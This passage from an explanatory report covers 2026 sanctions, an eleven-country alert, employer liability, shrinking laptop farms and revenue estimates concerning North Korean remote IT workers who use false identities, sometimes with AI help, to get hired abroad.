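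On 28 October, the U.S. Treasury imposed further sanctions on ten people and one company, First Financial and Technical Development Center. Six of the people were IT workers who had earned at least $750,000 for the company since 2025. The Treasury also accused the company of helping workers use AI to get hired (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). Australia and the European Union imposed their own sanctions that month (The Korea Times, 2026, *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses*).

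Two Russians on the October list, Vitold Obertas and Ilya Boykov, allegedly laundered money for Amnokgang, the company from the March list. Greig gives about $3.5 million for each. The amounts for Obertas in Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity Over North Korean IT* (2026) add up to about $3.25 million, in cryptocurrency and other currencies. The alleged laundering began in 2024 for Boykov and in January 2025 for Obertas, and neither account divides the money by date. Most of it could have moved before March, so these totals don't show that the March sanctions failed.

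### The alert of July 2026

The FBI published an alert dated 31 July 2026 from eleven countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In it, the countries wrote that North Korean IT workers use increasingly sophisticated methods, "including the integration of AI", to hide their identities and expand around the world. AI otherwise comes up only in the alert's list of warning signs, which includes video that looks artificial.

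The governments asked online job platforms to review identity documents strictly, require in-person interviews and introduce systems that flag unusual account details. They asked employers to learn the warning signs and guard against them. The alert does not create a new penalty for platforms that ignore these requests.

The eleven governments that signed the alert based part of their case on UN Security Council Resolution 2397, which requires countries to send North Korean workers home, with limited exceptions. The resolution is poorly suited to remote work because a person can earn a salary from a company in Ohio without leaving Pyongyang. Other workers may be in China, for example in Shenyang, and neither China nor Russia signed the alert. The eleven governments can enforce their own laws against companies and facilitators in their countries, but they can't send home workers who live elsewhere.

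They also noted that North Korea remains on the blacklist of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. They wrote that the country has still become more connected to the international financial system, partly through its IT workers.

### Companies that paid a worker unknowingly

Paying a North Korean IT worker may break the law in many countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea. The United States can impose civil penalties for sanctions violations under strict liability, so the government doesn't have to show that the company knew whom it was paying. A company could break the rules even if it checked the applicant's documents, interviewed them and paid an ordinary salary into an American account.

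If the worker could open restricted technical files, such as those at the Californian contractor, even a company that hired the worker unwittingly may be liable under export controls as well as sanctions, according to Baker McKenzie. The company may also have to notify people whose personal data the worker has seen.

So far, prosecutors have treated employers as victims. None of the Justice Department announcements described above includes charges against a company that hired one of the workers, and the judge in Knoot's case ordered him to pay the companies $15,100 in restitution. But the Treasury can still impose civil penalties on employers without a prosecution.

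Once a company discovers the fraud, state law may require it to pay the dismissed employee's final wages by a deadline, while sanctions law generally forbids paying someone who works for North Korea. Welling and colleagues suggest that companies take legal advice before making any such payment and consider holding the money in a blocked or escrow account. They also warn that a worker may demand "severance" that is really extortion. Companies should decide whether to voluntarily report the case to the authorities, and should save the computer records before anyone wipes the laptop.

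### Smaller laptop farms

The FBI has reported a move to smaller laptop farms, which is the clearest sign that enforcement has changed the scheme. The published results of raids fit that report.

| Raid | Places | What agents seized | Average per place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chapman's house, October 2023 | 1 | More than 90 laptops | More than 90 |
| Wang case, October 2024 | 8 | More than 70 laptops and remote-access devices | About 9 |
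| Fourteen states, June 2025 | 21 | About 137 laptops | 6 or 7 |
| Texas, September 2026 | More than 40 | About 187 laptops and KVM devices | Fewer than 5 |

The trend in the last column is less clear than it looks. Chapman's farm was exceptionally large, and small ones, including Knoot's, already existed at the time. Some of the places were only suspected farms, so agents may have found little or nothing there. Investigators may also have become better at finding small farms, which would lower the average even if the workers had changed nothing. The Florida closet that Nisos saw in 2025 still had about 20 laptops in use.

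To spread the laptops out, the workers have to recruit, pay and supervise more facilitators, any of whom might go to the police. The wider use of paid helpers creates similar burdens. Enforcement has therefore probably made the scheme more expensive to run. North Korea may not be earning less from it, however, because a team could pay its extra helpers out of the wages from extra jobs.

The sums in the court cases are small compared with estimates of the whole programme's income. Chapman's case and the others described here with a published total for wages or revenue add up to about $28 million, earned over roughly six years. MSMT's lowest estimate for 2024 alone was $350 million. Raids also end jobs that never appear in an indictment, so their effect is larger than these totals show, but it would have to be much larger for the raids to have removed a large share of the income.

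No published estimate shows whether these measures have worked. In March 2026, American officials were still citing the figure for 2024, which predates most of the sentences and sanctions. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expected the disruption from the Texas raids to be short-lived. An estimate for 2026, made the same way as the 2024 one, would be a better test than the number of laptops seized.
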